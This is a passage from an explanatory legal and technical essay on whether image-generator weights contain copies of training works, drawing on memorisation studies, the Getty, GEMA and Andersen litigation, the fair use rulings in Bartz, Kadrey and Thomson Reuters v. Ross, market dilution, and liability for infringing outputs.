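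In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the copyright claims against all four companies proceed. He found it plausible that the models contained the artists' works, and he didn't think it mattered at that stage whether they were stored only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He also allowed a claim that Stability had induced infringement by its users, on the theory that running the model necessarily involves copies of protected works. Stability said that any reproduction of training pictures was a glitch, while the artists said it was how the product worked. The judge left that dispute to be decided on the evidence.

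This order only decided a motion to dismiss, though some headlines at the time described it as a ruling that Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy. Mostaque's boast helped the artists as an allegation at that stage, but at summary judgment experts will be able to explain why it can't be literally correct.

In February 2026 the judge postponed the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, and in September he postponed it again, to 29 September 2027. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), he will decide at the same hearing whether the artists can represent a class. The opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and the motions on 17 June 2027. He has not set a trial date. He wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." The copyright claims continue against all four companies, along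 with claims against Midjourney about the use of artists' names and the look of their work.

Much will depend on the experts, and the artists have already had a setback. Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023) lists a July 2025 ruling that barred their expert from seeing the companies' source code and confidential information because his work made him a "functional competitor".

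### What it means for weights to contain a picture

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, either directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". The object does not have to look like a picture. A JPEG file, like a trained model, is a list of numbers that leaves out some of the original detail.

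In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that if someone can get a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a training work out of a model, that work must already have been in the model, because a short prompt could not have supplied it. They limit the argument to memorised works and do not treat everything a model learns as a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office took much the same view in the third part of its AI report (2025). It thought that whether a model is a copy of a work depends on whether the weights have retained substantial protected expression from that work.

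Developers reply that the weights record patterns across many pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Mostaque's figures support them. Going from 100,000 gigabytes to two is a 50,000-fold reduction, which would leave a 500-kilobyte photograph with 10 bytes, about enough for a short word. That is too little to rebuild a photograph, so Stable Diffusion can't contain copies of everything in its training data.

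But the average is a poor guide to how much of any particular picture the model stores. A hundred pictures at 10 kilobytes each would take up one megabyte, a two-thousandth of the file. The model could easily have room for a few memorised pictures out of billions, and the arithmetic can't show whose pictures those are.

Some artists have argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work of its training data even if it has memorised nothing. This argument has done badly in court. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court as Judge Orrick, called a version of it "nonsensical" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors. He could not see how a language model was itself a recasting or adaptation of any of their books. On that view, artists have to show that the model retains something from a particular picture, and researchers have tested how often models do.

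### Getting training pictures back out

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tried to recover training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They picked the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. Each image started from different random noise, so images generated from the same caption should normally differ. When many were almost identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared them with the training picture.

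An automatic test with a strict threshold confirmed 94 copies, and checking by eye raised the total to 109, about 0.03% of the captions the researchers tried. Most were photographs of recognisable people, and the rest were mainly products, logos and posters, with some other art. Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 duplicates in the training data, although the researchers had deliberately looked among heavily duplicated pictures.

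A model can sometimes reproduce a picture that appeared only once in its training data. Researchers extracted three such pictures from Imagen, a Google model, after trying 500 unusual ones. The same method extracted none from Stable Diffusion, even after 10,000 attempts.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) got a much higher figure in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* They generated pictures from 9,000 random training captions and compared them with 12 million training pictures, using software built to detect copied images. About 1.88% of the generated pictures scored above the similarity level at which the researchers usually saw copying. They counted a picture even if it reproduced only an object or a background, while Carlini and colleagues counted only near-identical copies of whole pictures. Somepalli and colleagues searched only a small part of the training data, so they probably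 missed some copies.

The looser definition may be more useful in a lawsuit, because a picture can infringe without matching the original pixel for pixel, as Columbia's film poster did. But a sofa or plain backdrop that reappears in an output may contain little protected expression, so the 1.88% isn't an infringement rate either.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduced copying but did not end it. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), Ryan Webster found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4 still produced what he called template verbatims, which keep most of a training image but vary part of it, such as the pattern on a product. A simple pixel comparison can miss the similarity, but a court comparing protected expression might still recognize it.

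Newer designs memorise as well. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested generators that predict a picture piece by piece, as the one OpenAI put into ChatGPT in 2025 does. They gave each model the opening pieces of training pictures and let it continue. From the largest version of a model called VAR, they recovered 698 of about 1.3 million training pictures. This figure isn't directly comparable with Carlini's 109, because the researchers supplied part of each picture and the training set was far smaller. An ordinary user who doesn't have the picture couldn't do this. The result is still quite strong evidence of what the weights retain, because the model had to supply the rest of each picture.

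All of these methods work best when researchers know what was in the training data. Companies such as Midjourney and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so outsiders can show that a current commercial model reproduces a well-known picture but can't measure how much it has memorised overall. Xing and colleagues' experiment with Van Gogh's name did not need the training data, and the swirling skies it produced suggest that motifs from famous paintings persist in later models, though a motif is less than a whole picture.

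### Why models memorise duplicates but learn styles

Training lowers the average error over all the pictures in the data. If picture $i$ appears $n_i$ times among $N$ pictures in total, and $\ell_i$ is the network's error on it, that average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\ell_i$$

A picture with 300 duplicates therefore counts 300 times as much in training as one that appears once, and getting its details right reduces the network's total error by 300 times as much. Suppose Petrie's lighthouse was sold as a poster and 300 shops put the same photograph of it online, while her other pictures appeared only on her website. A model trained on all of them would be far more likely to memorise the lighthouse than the others.

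Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures. They extracted 1,280 of the training pictures from about a million generated images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, they extracted 986, so removing duplicates reduced memorisation but left most of it.

In a second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli and colleagues found that a model is most likely to reproduce a duplicated training picture when every duplicate has the same caption. The caption then works like a label for that picture. Varying the captions reduced the copying.

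An artist's name usually appears in the captions of many different compositions, so it can't serve as a label for any one of them. This suggests a simple test, which is to repeat a prompt with new random noise. If the composition stays the same, the model has probably memorised a picture, but if each attempt gives a new composition in the same manner, it has learned a style.

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained pairs of networks on photographs of faces, with no photographs shared between the two training sets. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its own training pictures. When each set held 100,000 photographs, both networks turned the same starting noise into almost the same new face. Because the networks had no training photographs in common, that face came from regularities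 present in both sets.

Whether a model memorises its training pictures depends on how long it is trained as well as how many pictures it is trained on. A network that reduced its training error as far as mathematically possible would generate only its training pictures. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that networks start making good new pictures after roughly the same amount of training, however many pictures are in the training set, and start memorising only later. The amount of training before memorisation began grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. Developers who stop training between these two points get a model that has learned general features without storing many examples.

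These experiments used small pictures and simple models, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to commercial generators, but they suggest that a LoRA is riskier than a base model. Someone who trains one for too long on thirty pictures can easily get a file that reproduces some of them, and with so few pictures it is also easy to check whether it does.

A style and a memorised picture can still overlap. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* is on so many posters and mugs that its sky has become part of what people associate with his name. The same could happen with a very popular picture by a living artist. The artist could then have a claim over that picture, but not over the rest of the style the model had learned.

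### London and Munich

Two European courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether weights can be copies, and reached opposite results. After Getty dropped its claim about training, its main remaining copyright claim in England was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making Stable Diffusion available there. English law calls dealing in infringing copies secondary infringement, which is different from being responsible for someone else's infringement. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the UK.

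On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Smith rejected the claim in the High Court case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. She agreed with Getty that an "article" could be intangible and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, accepted that downloading one could count as importing it. But she held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and wrote that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

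The judge's conclusion is narrower than it sounds. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the model stored its works. Getty argued that a product made by copying was an infringing copy even if it contained no copies, which would have covered a model that had memorised nothing. The judge was therefore right to think that the claim stretched the word "copy", but she did not have to decide whether the result would be different if a photographer extracted a photograph from the weights.

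Her finding also concerned only Getty's works, not every picture in the training data. Carlini and colleagues had extracted other people's pictures from a version of the same model. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* reports her finding that version 1 models, which were trained on watermarked pictures, often generated watermarks. A network would be expected to retain a mark repeated across millions of photographs. The generated watermarks supported a limited finding of trade mark infringement, but they didn't show that the model had kept any of the photographs underneath.

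GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. The models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, held the lyrics only as probability values. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains that the court still counted this as reproduction, because EU law covers reproduction "in any form".

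The court inferred what the model's weights contained from its training data and outputs. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court reasoned that if a work was in the training data and the model can output it, that is evidence of a reproduction inside the model. The inference is strong for long, distinctive lyrics, because a model is unlikely to produce several exact lines by chance. It is weaker for short phrases. For pictures, someone would first have to decide whether the output was close enough to count as the same work.

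The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an AI music generator. It found that versions of Suno's model stored on German servers contained songs that people could reconstruct from short prompts. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. The court also held that the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them, did not cover keeping whole works in the model's weights. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* traces that reasoning to the OpenAI ruling.

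The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions the court's description of GEMA's prompts as simple and open-ended, because GEMA had typed in complete lyrics. Lyrics that the user typed in are not evidence of memorisation when they appear in the output, but a matching melody can be, since the user didn't supply it. The article also notes that hits such as "Atemlos durch die Nacht" are widely available online, which makes them more likely to be memorised than obscure songs, so the ruling may help the owners of famous works most.

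Whether a trained model is itself a copy affects the remedy. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. A filter that blocks infringing outputs would not satisfy such an order, because the works would still be in the weights. The company would have to retrain the model, find a reliable way to remove the songs from it, or withdraw it.

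The English and German rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In GEMA's case, the Munich court had evidence that the models reproduced particular works, while Getty didn't claim that its photographs were stored in the model. Given the other case's evidence and arguments, an English judge might find a copy and a German judge might not. Neither ruling would help an illustrator whose style a model imitates if nobody can get the model to reproduce the illustrator's pictures.

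Both cases have gone to appeal. Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a new point on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Getty was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Because Getty abandoned its claim about training, the appeal can't settle whether training a model in the UK infringes copyright.

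OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* mentions a possible reference to the EU's Court of Justice. If that court decided whether probability values can be a reproduction, its answer would bind judges throughout the EU and apply to pictures as well as lyrics.

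## Fair use in training, and harm from imitation without copying

Suppose a developer downloads 300 of Nora Petrie's pictures, trains an image generator on them and blocks every output that closely resembles any of them. Users can get her teal seas and grainy shadows, but not her lighthouse. Petrie has no claim over those outputs, because they share only her style. But the developer made 300 copies of her pictures, which infringe her copyright unless an exception applies.

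In the United States, the developer would normally rely on fair use. Under the Warhol ruling, that defence depends on the particular use the owner complains about, so a court may have to consider downloading, training and output separately.

Style matters again at this stage because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market. If Petrie loses customers to a model that imitates her style, she can argue that her lost sales count against fair use even though no output infringes. One federal judge has endorsed this argument, known as market dilution, and another has rejected it.

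### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases about language models trained on books. Both found the training highly transformative, but they disagreed about piracy and about competition from the models' output.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent library and trained on selections from it. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately:

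1. **Training** was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", and the authors didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books.
2. **Scanning the purchased books** was fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones.
3. **Building a library from pirated books** was not fair use, even if the company later used some of them for training.

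Alsup accepted that Claude could help less capable writers produce books that competed with the authors' own, but he didn't think this counted as harm under the fourth factor. He compared the authors' objection to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works.

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of lost sales. With about 480,000 works at stake, the company could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work.

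Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic was paying for how it had acquired and kept the books, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. Mills's treatment of the sum as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material is therefore misleading. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

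The piracy ruling is less useful to most illustrators because collections such as LAION point to pictures on ordinary web pages, where the artist or a client has usually posted them for anyone to view. An artist might instead claim that a developer bypassed a technical barrier. Canadian news publishers made a similar claim against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Mills.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models, which the company had trained on books from pirate libraries. Unlike Alsup, Judge Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training they served. He then considered three kinds of market harm:

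- **Reproduction.** Llama couldn't produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them, so it was no substitute for reading one.
- **Lost licence fees.** The authors said that Meta should have paid them for training rights. Chhabria rejected this as circular.
- **Market dilution.** Llama might help people flood the market with competing books. Chhabria thought this could often win a case, but the authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it.

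Meta won because it had offered expert evidence that its models hadn't reduced the authors' sales. But Chhabria wrote that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", and he thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The case was not a class action, so the result affects only thirteen people.

Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because teaching children to write doesn't give one person a product that can generate countless competing works with very little time or effort. This answers the comparison well, but it doesn't by itself explain why copyright should protect authors from competition that copies nothing of theirs. Chhabria also didn't base his decision on his remarks about dilution.

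### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit issued the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The case did not involve books or pictures.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question, four to six passages, and a grade for each passage based on how well it answered the question. The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.

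In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair, though he had earlier thought it might be, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes. The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which a company copied material to build a direct competitor (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

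Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

The court also considered a market for training data, which Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count. Mills quotes its finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters trained its own tools on the headnotes, and the court didn't think the market was disproved just because the company hadn't licensed the headnotes to others. An illustrator could make a similar argument if developers were already paying for pictures like hers.

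Ross's search engine returned only passages from public court opinions, which nobody owns. According to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Ross's lawyers had asked the court whether fair use protects training for a tool "that produced only non-infringing outputs". The court ruled that it did not in this case, which supports Petrie's right to complain about the training copies even when every output is harmless.

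The Ross ruling doesn't mean that training an image generator falls outside fair use. The opinion notes that Ross's program was "not a generative AI" and created no new expression. Some reports made the ruling seem broader. The headline of Mills's article suggests that a licensing market is enough to block fair use, and the article wrongly implies that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*, a California case that had settled. TechSpot's headline makes the ruling sound like a general rule about editorial work, although the article explains that Ross was building a competitor.

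| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material copied | Books, both bought and pirated | Pirated books | Summaries of legal points |
| What the system produces | New text | New text | Passages from court opinions |
| Was the training transformative? | Yes, exceedingly | Yes, highly | Barely |
| Does a lost market for training licences count? | No | No | Yes |
| Does competition from the product count? | No | It can, but the authors had no evidence | Yes, from a direct rival |
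| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence offered | No |

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the Third Circuit's reasoning will apply. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, titled a piece *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the decision almost immediately.

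The same appeals court had taken a more generous view of copying in April 2026, when it held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website was probably making fair use of building standards it had republished word for word, because it was telling people what the law required. The law firm Sterne Kessler points out that the standards' owner had not proved that the site was taking its market. Thomson Reuters had much better evidence of harm. The two cases suggest that proof of lost business may matter more than how much someone copied.

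Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticized Bibas's trial ruling for "barely" engaging with the relevant cases, but conceded that his view of market harm might be reasonable because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

### No ruling yet on an image generator

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether training an image generator is fair use. Judge Orrick won't hear arguments on summary judgment in the artists' case against Stability AI until September 2027, and Getty's suit in California is still pending.

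An image generator makes new pictures, so in that respect it is closer to Claude or Llama than to Ross's search engine, and a judge could well find its training highly transformative. But its market may be closer to Ross's. A magazine that needs a photograph of a wind farm can license one from Getty or generate one, and either serves the same purpose on the page. Getty also licenses the pictures it says Stability copied, so it can point to a market for those works.

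An illustrator like Petrie has a harder time showing market harm. Someone who generates a tram depot in her style would not otherwise have licensed her lighthouse illustration, so she needs some version of the dilution argument.

### The market dilution argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The fourth factor covers sales lost to outputs that don't infringe.
2. Training on copyrighted works causes those losses.
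3. The losses fall on the market for the plaintiff's own works.
4. The losses outweigh the benefits of the training.

The text of section 107 gives some support for counting non-infringing outputs. It refers to the "effect of the use upon the potential market for or value of" the work, without specifying that the effect must come from an infringing copy. Chhabria and the U.S. Copyright Office both read it this way, though the Office acknowledged in the third part of its AI report that this was "uncharted territory". The Office thought generated works could dilute the market for works like those in the training data, "including by generating material stylistically similar to those works".

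That sentence is the clearest official support for treating stylistic imitation as market harm, but like the part on style, it doesn't bind courts. It appears in a pre-publication version that the Office released on 9 May 2025, saying it expected no substantive changes in the final one. The next day, President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who sued over it.

Courts, however, have never counted every effect on a market. In the case about 2 Live Crew's parody, the Supreme Court said that if a parody destroys demand for a song the way a harsh review might, the songwriter has no claim over that loss. Courts count substitution, where people take the new work instead of the old one. Generated pictures can substitute for an illustrator's, but they may do so because they are cheap and good enough, and copyright protects neither quality.

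*Ross* gives the argument partial support. The search engine's answers did not infringe, but the competition they created weighed against the company. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which represents creators' groups, asked the Third Circuit to recognise market dilution as well. Thomson Reuters had a simpler case, though. One company had copied its work to replace one product, so Thomson Reuters didn't need to show that many unrelated works had displaced its own.

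Causation is harder to prove than the argument's supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose Petrie used to license 40 of her existing pictures a year to publishers and now licenses 25. She might have lost 12 of those 15 licenses even if the model had never trained on her pictures, because publishers now generate pictures of all kinds. Copying her work would then explain only three of the lost licenses.

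Verma and colleagues found that a model needs a minimum number of pictures to imitate a style. This suggests which losses an artist could trace to her own work. If removing Petrie's pictures from the training data would make her name useless in a prompt, then copying her work probably caused her to lose sales to pictures that people request by her name, but probably not to seaside pictures in general.

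Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread". Her lawyers could therefore argue that the court should instead compare the actual model with one whose developer had used no unlicensed pictures. That would prevent each of a million artists from losing because no single artist's pictures matter much. But if a model trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures could compete almost as well, the unlicensed copying would still explain little of the harm.

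The harm must fall on the plaintiff's own works, which is a particular problem for illustrators. The statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", which means a picture that already exists, but much of an illustrator's income comes from commissions for pictures she hasn't made yet. A publisher who generates a cover instead of hiring Petrie has taken work from her, but hasn't necessarily reduced the value of her lighthouse picture. Stock photographers are in a better position because they sell existing pictures.

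Courts could answer that the works in an artist's portfolio support one another's value, so many imitations would lower the price of her old pictures as well as demand for new ones. That seems plausible, but she would need evidence. Chhabria expected the effect to vary between kinds of work. He thought generated romance or spy novels might displace many human ones, but readers who want a book by a famous author would still buy it. He worried more that the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. The effect probably varies for illustrators too. A collector who wants a picture by a celebrated artist won't accept an imitation, but a café that wants a cheerful poster may not care who made it.

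Even proven harm has to outweigh the reasons for allowing the use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges should consider the public benefits of the copying as well as the owner's losses. Image generators let people who can't draw illustrate a story or a lost pet notice, and few of them would have hired an artist. But Chhabria rejected the suggestion that ruling against developers would stop the technology. He thought that if copyrighted works are as valuable for training as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Paying a few large publishers is easier than paying the unknown owners of billions of web pictures.

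### Whether this protects style by another route

Critics object that market dilution would give artists, through fair use, the protection for style that section 102(b) denies them. Petrie can't stop a rival illustrator from painting teal seas or recover the sales she loses to that rival. But if a developer loses its fair use defence because its model produces teal seas, Petrie is in effect charging for her style.

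*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) solidly supports this objection. Google had scanned millions of whole books to make them searchable, and it showed users short snippets. The Second Circuit accepted that some people might find a fact in a snippet and decide not to buy the book, but said such a loss generally wouldn't count because copyright doesn't cover facts. Sales lost to an imitation of style look similar, since copyright doesn't cover style either.

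Supporters of dilution reply that the rival illustrator only looked at Petrie's pictures, which requires no permission, while the developer copied them and now wants a court to excuse the copying. It is reasonable to ask what would happen to artists if courts excused everyone who did the same. Petrie also doesn't gain control over pictures of teal seas, because the developer can license her work, or train without it and sell as many teal seas as it likes.

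This reply explains why imitation might matter for a developer but not for a human rival. It doesn't fully answer the Google case, in which Google had also made complete copies and the court still disregarded sales lost to unprotected facts. *Sega v. Accolade*, which binds trial courts in California, also poses a problem for the argument, because the Ninth Circuit didn't let Sega use copyright to keep out Accolade, a competitor whose games were original. Chhabria's best ground for treating image generators differently is scale, since one model can supply pictures to millions of people, whereas Accolade had to write each game itself.

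The objection is most convincing when an artist complains about a base model that competes with everyone, because she is asking for protection from a cheaper way of making pictures. It is less convincing against someone who sells covers made with the LoRA of Petrie's pictures, having copied only Petrie's work in order to replace her. Ross did something similar to Westlaw, although its program, unlike the LoRA, made nothing new.

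Caution also makes sense in practice, because harm from imitation that infringes nothing could lead to a remedy that goes far beyond that harm. If the fair use defense fails, the artist can seek statutory damages for each registered picture without proving any lost sales, and may ask for an order against the model itself. Japan's guidance largely avoids this problem, since it generally disregards sales lost to imitations of style alone.

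### Whether readers prefer the imitation

The writers who sued in *Kadrey* lost partly because they had no evidence that generated books could take their readers. A few months later, Tuhin Chakrabarty, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon published an experiment on that question, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). The study directly addresses the fourth factor.

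The researchers asked writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same task. Then 159 expert writers and ordinary readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were human. For each pair, they chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

When the models had only prompts and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations. The odds ratios were 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers mean a stronger preference for the human writers. Ordinary readers' answers were mixed.

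The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, and the preference reversed. For the experts, the odds ratio rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, and ordinary readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the earlier passages but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers put at 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically charge. The $81 does not include the human work of turning passages into a publishable book.

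This is strong evidence that training a model on one author's works can produce imitations that readers prefer to those written by skilled people. It is also good evidence that the training caused the preference, because the same kind of model did much worse without it. But it supports a claim against someone who fine-tunes a model on a particular author more strongly than a claim against the developer of a general model. The readers judged short passages and didn't buy anything, so the study can't show how many sales an author would lose. They also compared the models' passages with other imitations, not with the original authors' writing.

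Imitations can probably substitute for originals more easily with pictures than with novels, because a buyer can judge a book cover in seconds, while a reader has to stay with a novel for hours. Fine-tuning a model to imitate a style is also inexpensive for pictures, as Shan and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Illustrators' work and income

Studies of freelance marketplaces best measure lost work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed almost 1.4 million jobs posted on a large freelancing site between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared jobs that software could easily take over with jobs that depended on manual skills. After image generators became widely available, posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to posts for manual jobs.

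In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after the release of DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers who sold design, image editing and art got 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4% less than freelancers in fields less exposed to AI. A good record didn't protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost more than others.

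Both studies compare similar workers before and after a sudden change, which makes them better evidence than the testimony the Copyright Office received about lost sales. They cover only the early image generators, so they may understate the effect of later ones. They also measure demand for new commissions, and a court might not treat that as the market for pictures an artist has already made.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) is closer to the statutory question, because it studies a marketplace for finished pictures. After the site allowed AI-generated images, the number of pictures for sale rose sharply, while the number of human-made ones fell. Buyers gained from the wider choice, which a developer could cite as a public benefit. An artist could cite the fall in human-made pictures as dilution.

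Artists' own reports suggest larger losses than the freelance studies do. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. The union received 787 replies from creators of all kinds. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply, and illustrators can't always tell why a client stopped hiring them.

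Some artists benefit from the same tools. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators produced 25% more work, and over time each view of their pictures became 50% more likely to earn a "favourite". Favourites don't measure income, though, and the extra pictures may increase competition for other artists.

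None of these studies of pictures separates the effect of style imitation from the effect of cheap image-making in general. A freelancer who loses a logo job to Midjourney counts as harmed even if the logo resembles nobody's work. To isolate the harm Petrie complains about, researchers could compare changes in licence fees for existing pictures by artists whose names produce a recognisable style in a popular generator and by similar artists whose names don't.

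## Who is liable for an infringing picture

Suppose someone types "a lighthouse at night by Nora Petrie" into an image generator, and the result reproduces her leaning tower, outside staircase and hanging boat. The user prints it as a poster. Even if a court finds the picture substantially similar to her painting and rejects fair use, Petrie has to decide whom to sue. US law offers her three kinds of claim:

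1. **Direct infringement by the user**, who asked for the picture and printed it.
2. **Direct infringement by the provider**, whose system made the picture.
3. **Secondary liability**, which makes the provider answer for the user's infringement. The provider's liability is *contributory* if it intended its service to be used to infringe, and *vicarious* if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

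Secondary liability depends on someone else's direct infringement, so the provider isn't secondarily liable if the picture shares only Petrie's style. The plaintiff must also identify actual infringements by users. According to Center for Art Law, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics initially lost their secondary claims because they hadn't alleged a specific infringement by a user.

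### A copy shop or a commissioned artist?

Direct infringement doesn't require intent, but the defendant must have done the copying, a requirement judges call volitional conduct. It goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a man posted Scientology texts to an online discussion group and an internet provider's computers copied them automatically. The judge wrote that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a customer merely uses a company's system to make a copy.

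The usual illustration is a copy shop, where customers make the copies if they work the photocopier themselves, but the shop makes them if a clerk takes the order and runs the machine. In *Cartoon Network*, the Second Circuit treated a cable company's remote recording service like a self-service photocopier. The company owned the computers that stored the programmes, but the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, because the system carried out the command automatically.

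The providers' best argument is that an image generator, like a photocopier, works automatically, and nobody at Midjourney decides to draw Yoda when a subscriber asks for him. But a photocopier only reproduces what the customer puts on the glass, while a generator adds the ears, the wrinkles and the robe when the user has typed only "Yoda". A human illustrator who took the same order would be the one doing the copying.

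In his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about streaming television, Justice Scalia distinguished video-on-demand services from photocopiers. Both respond automatically, but he thought video-on-demand services were different because they "choose the content". It's debatable whether image generators fit that description. Their developers decide what goes into the training data, but a company that downloads billions of pictures hasn't picked out Yoda in the way that a streaming service picks a film.

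In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the suits against Midjourney and Stability AI in California, *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) requires a plaintiff to show that the company did more than operate its website, for example by selecting the material or instigating the copying. No US appeals court appears to have applied this rule to an image generator.

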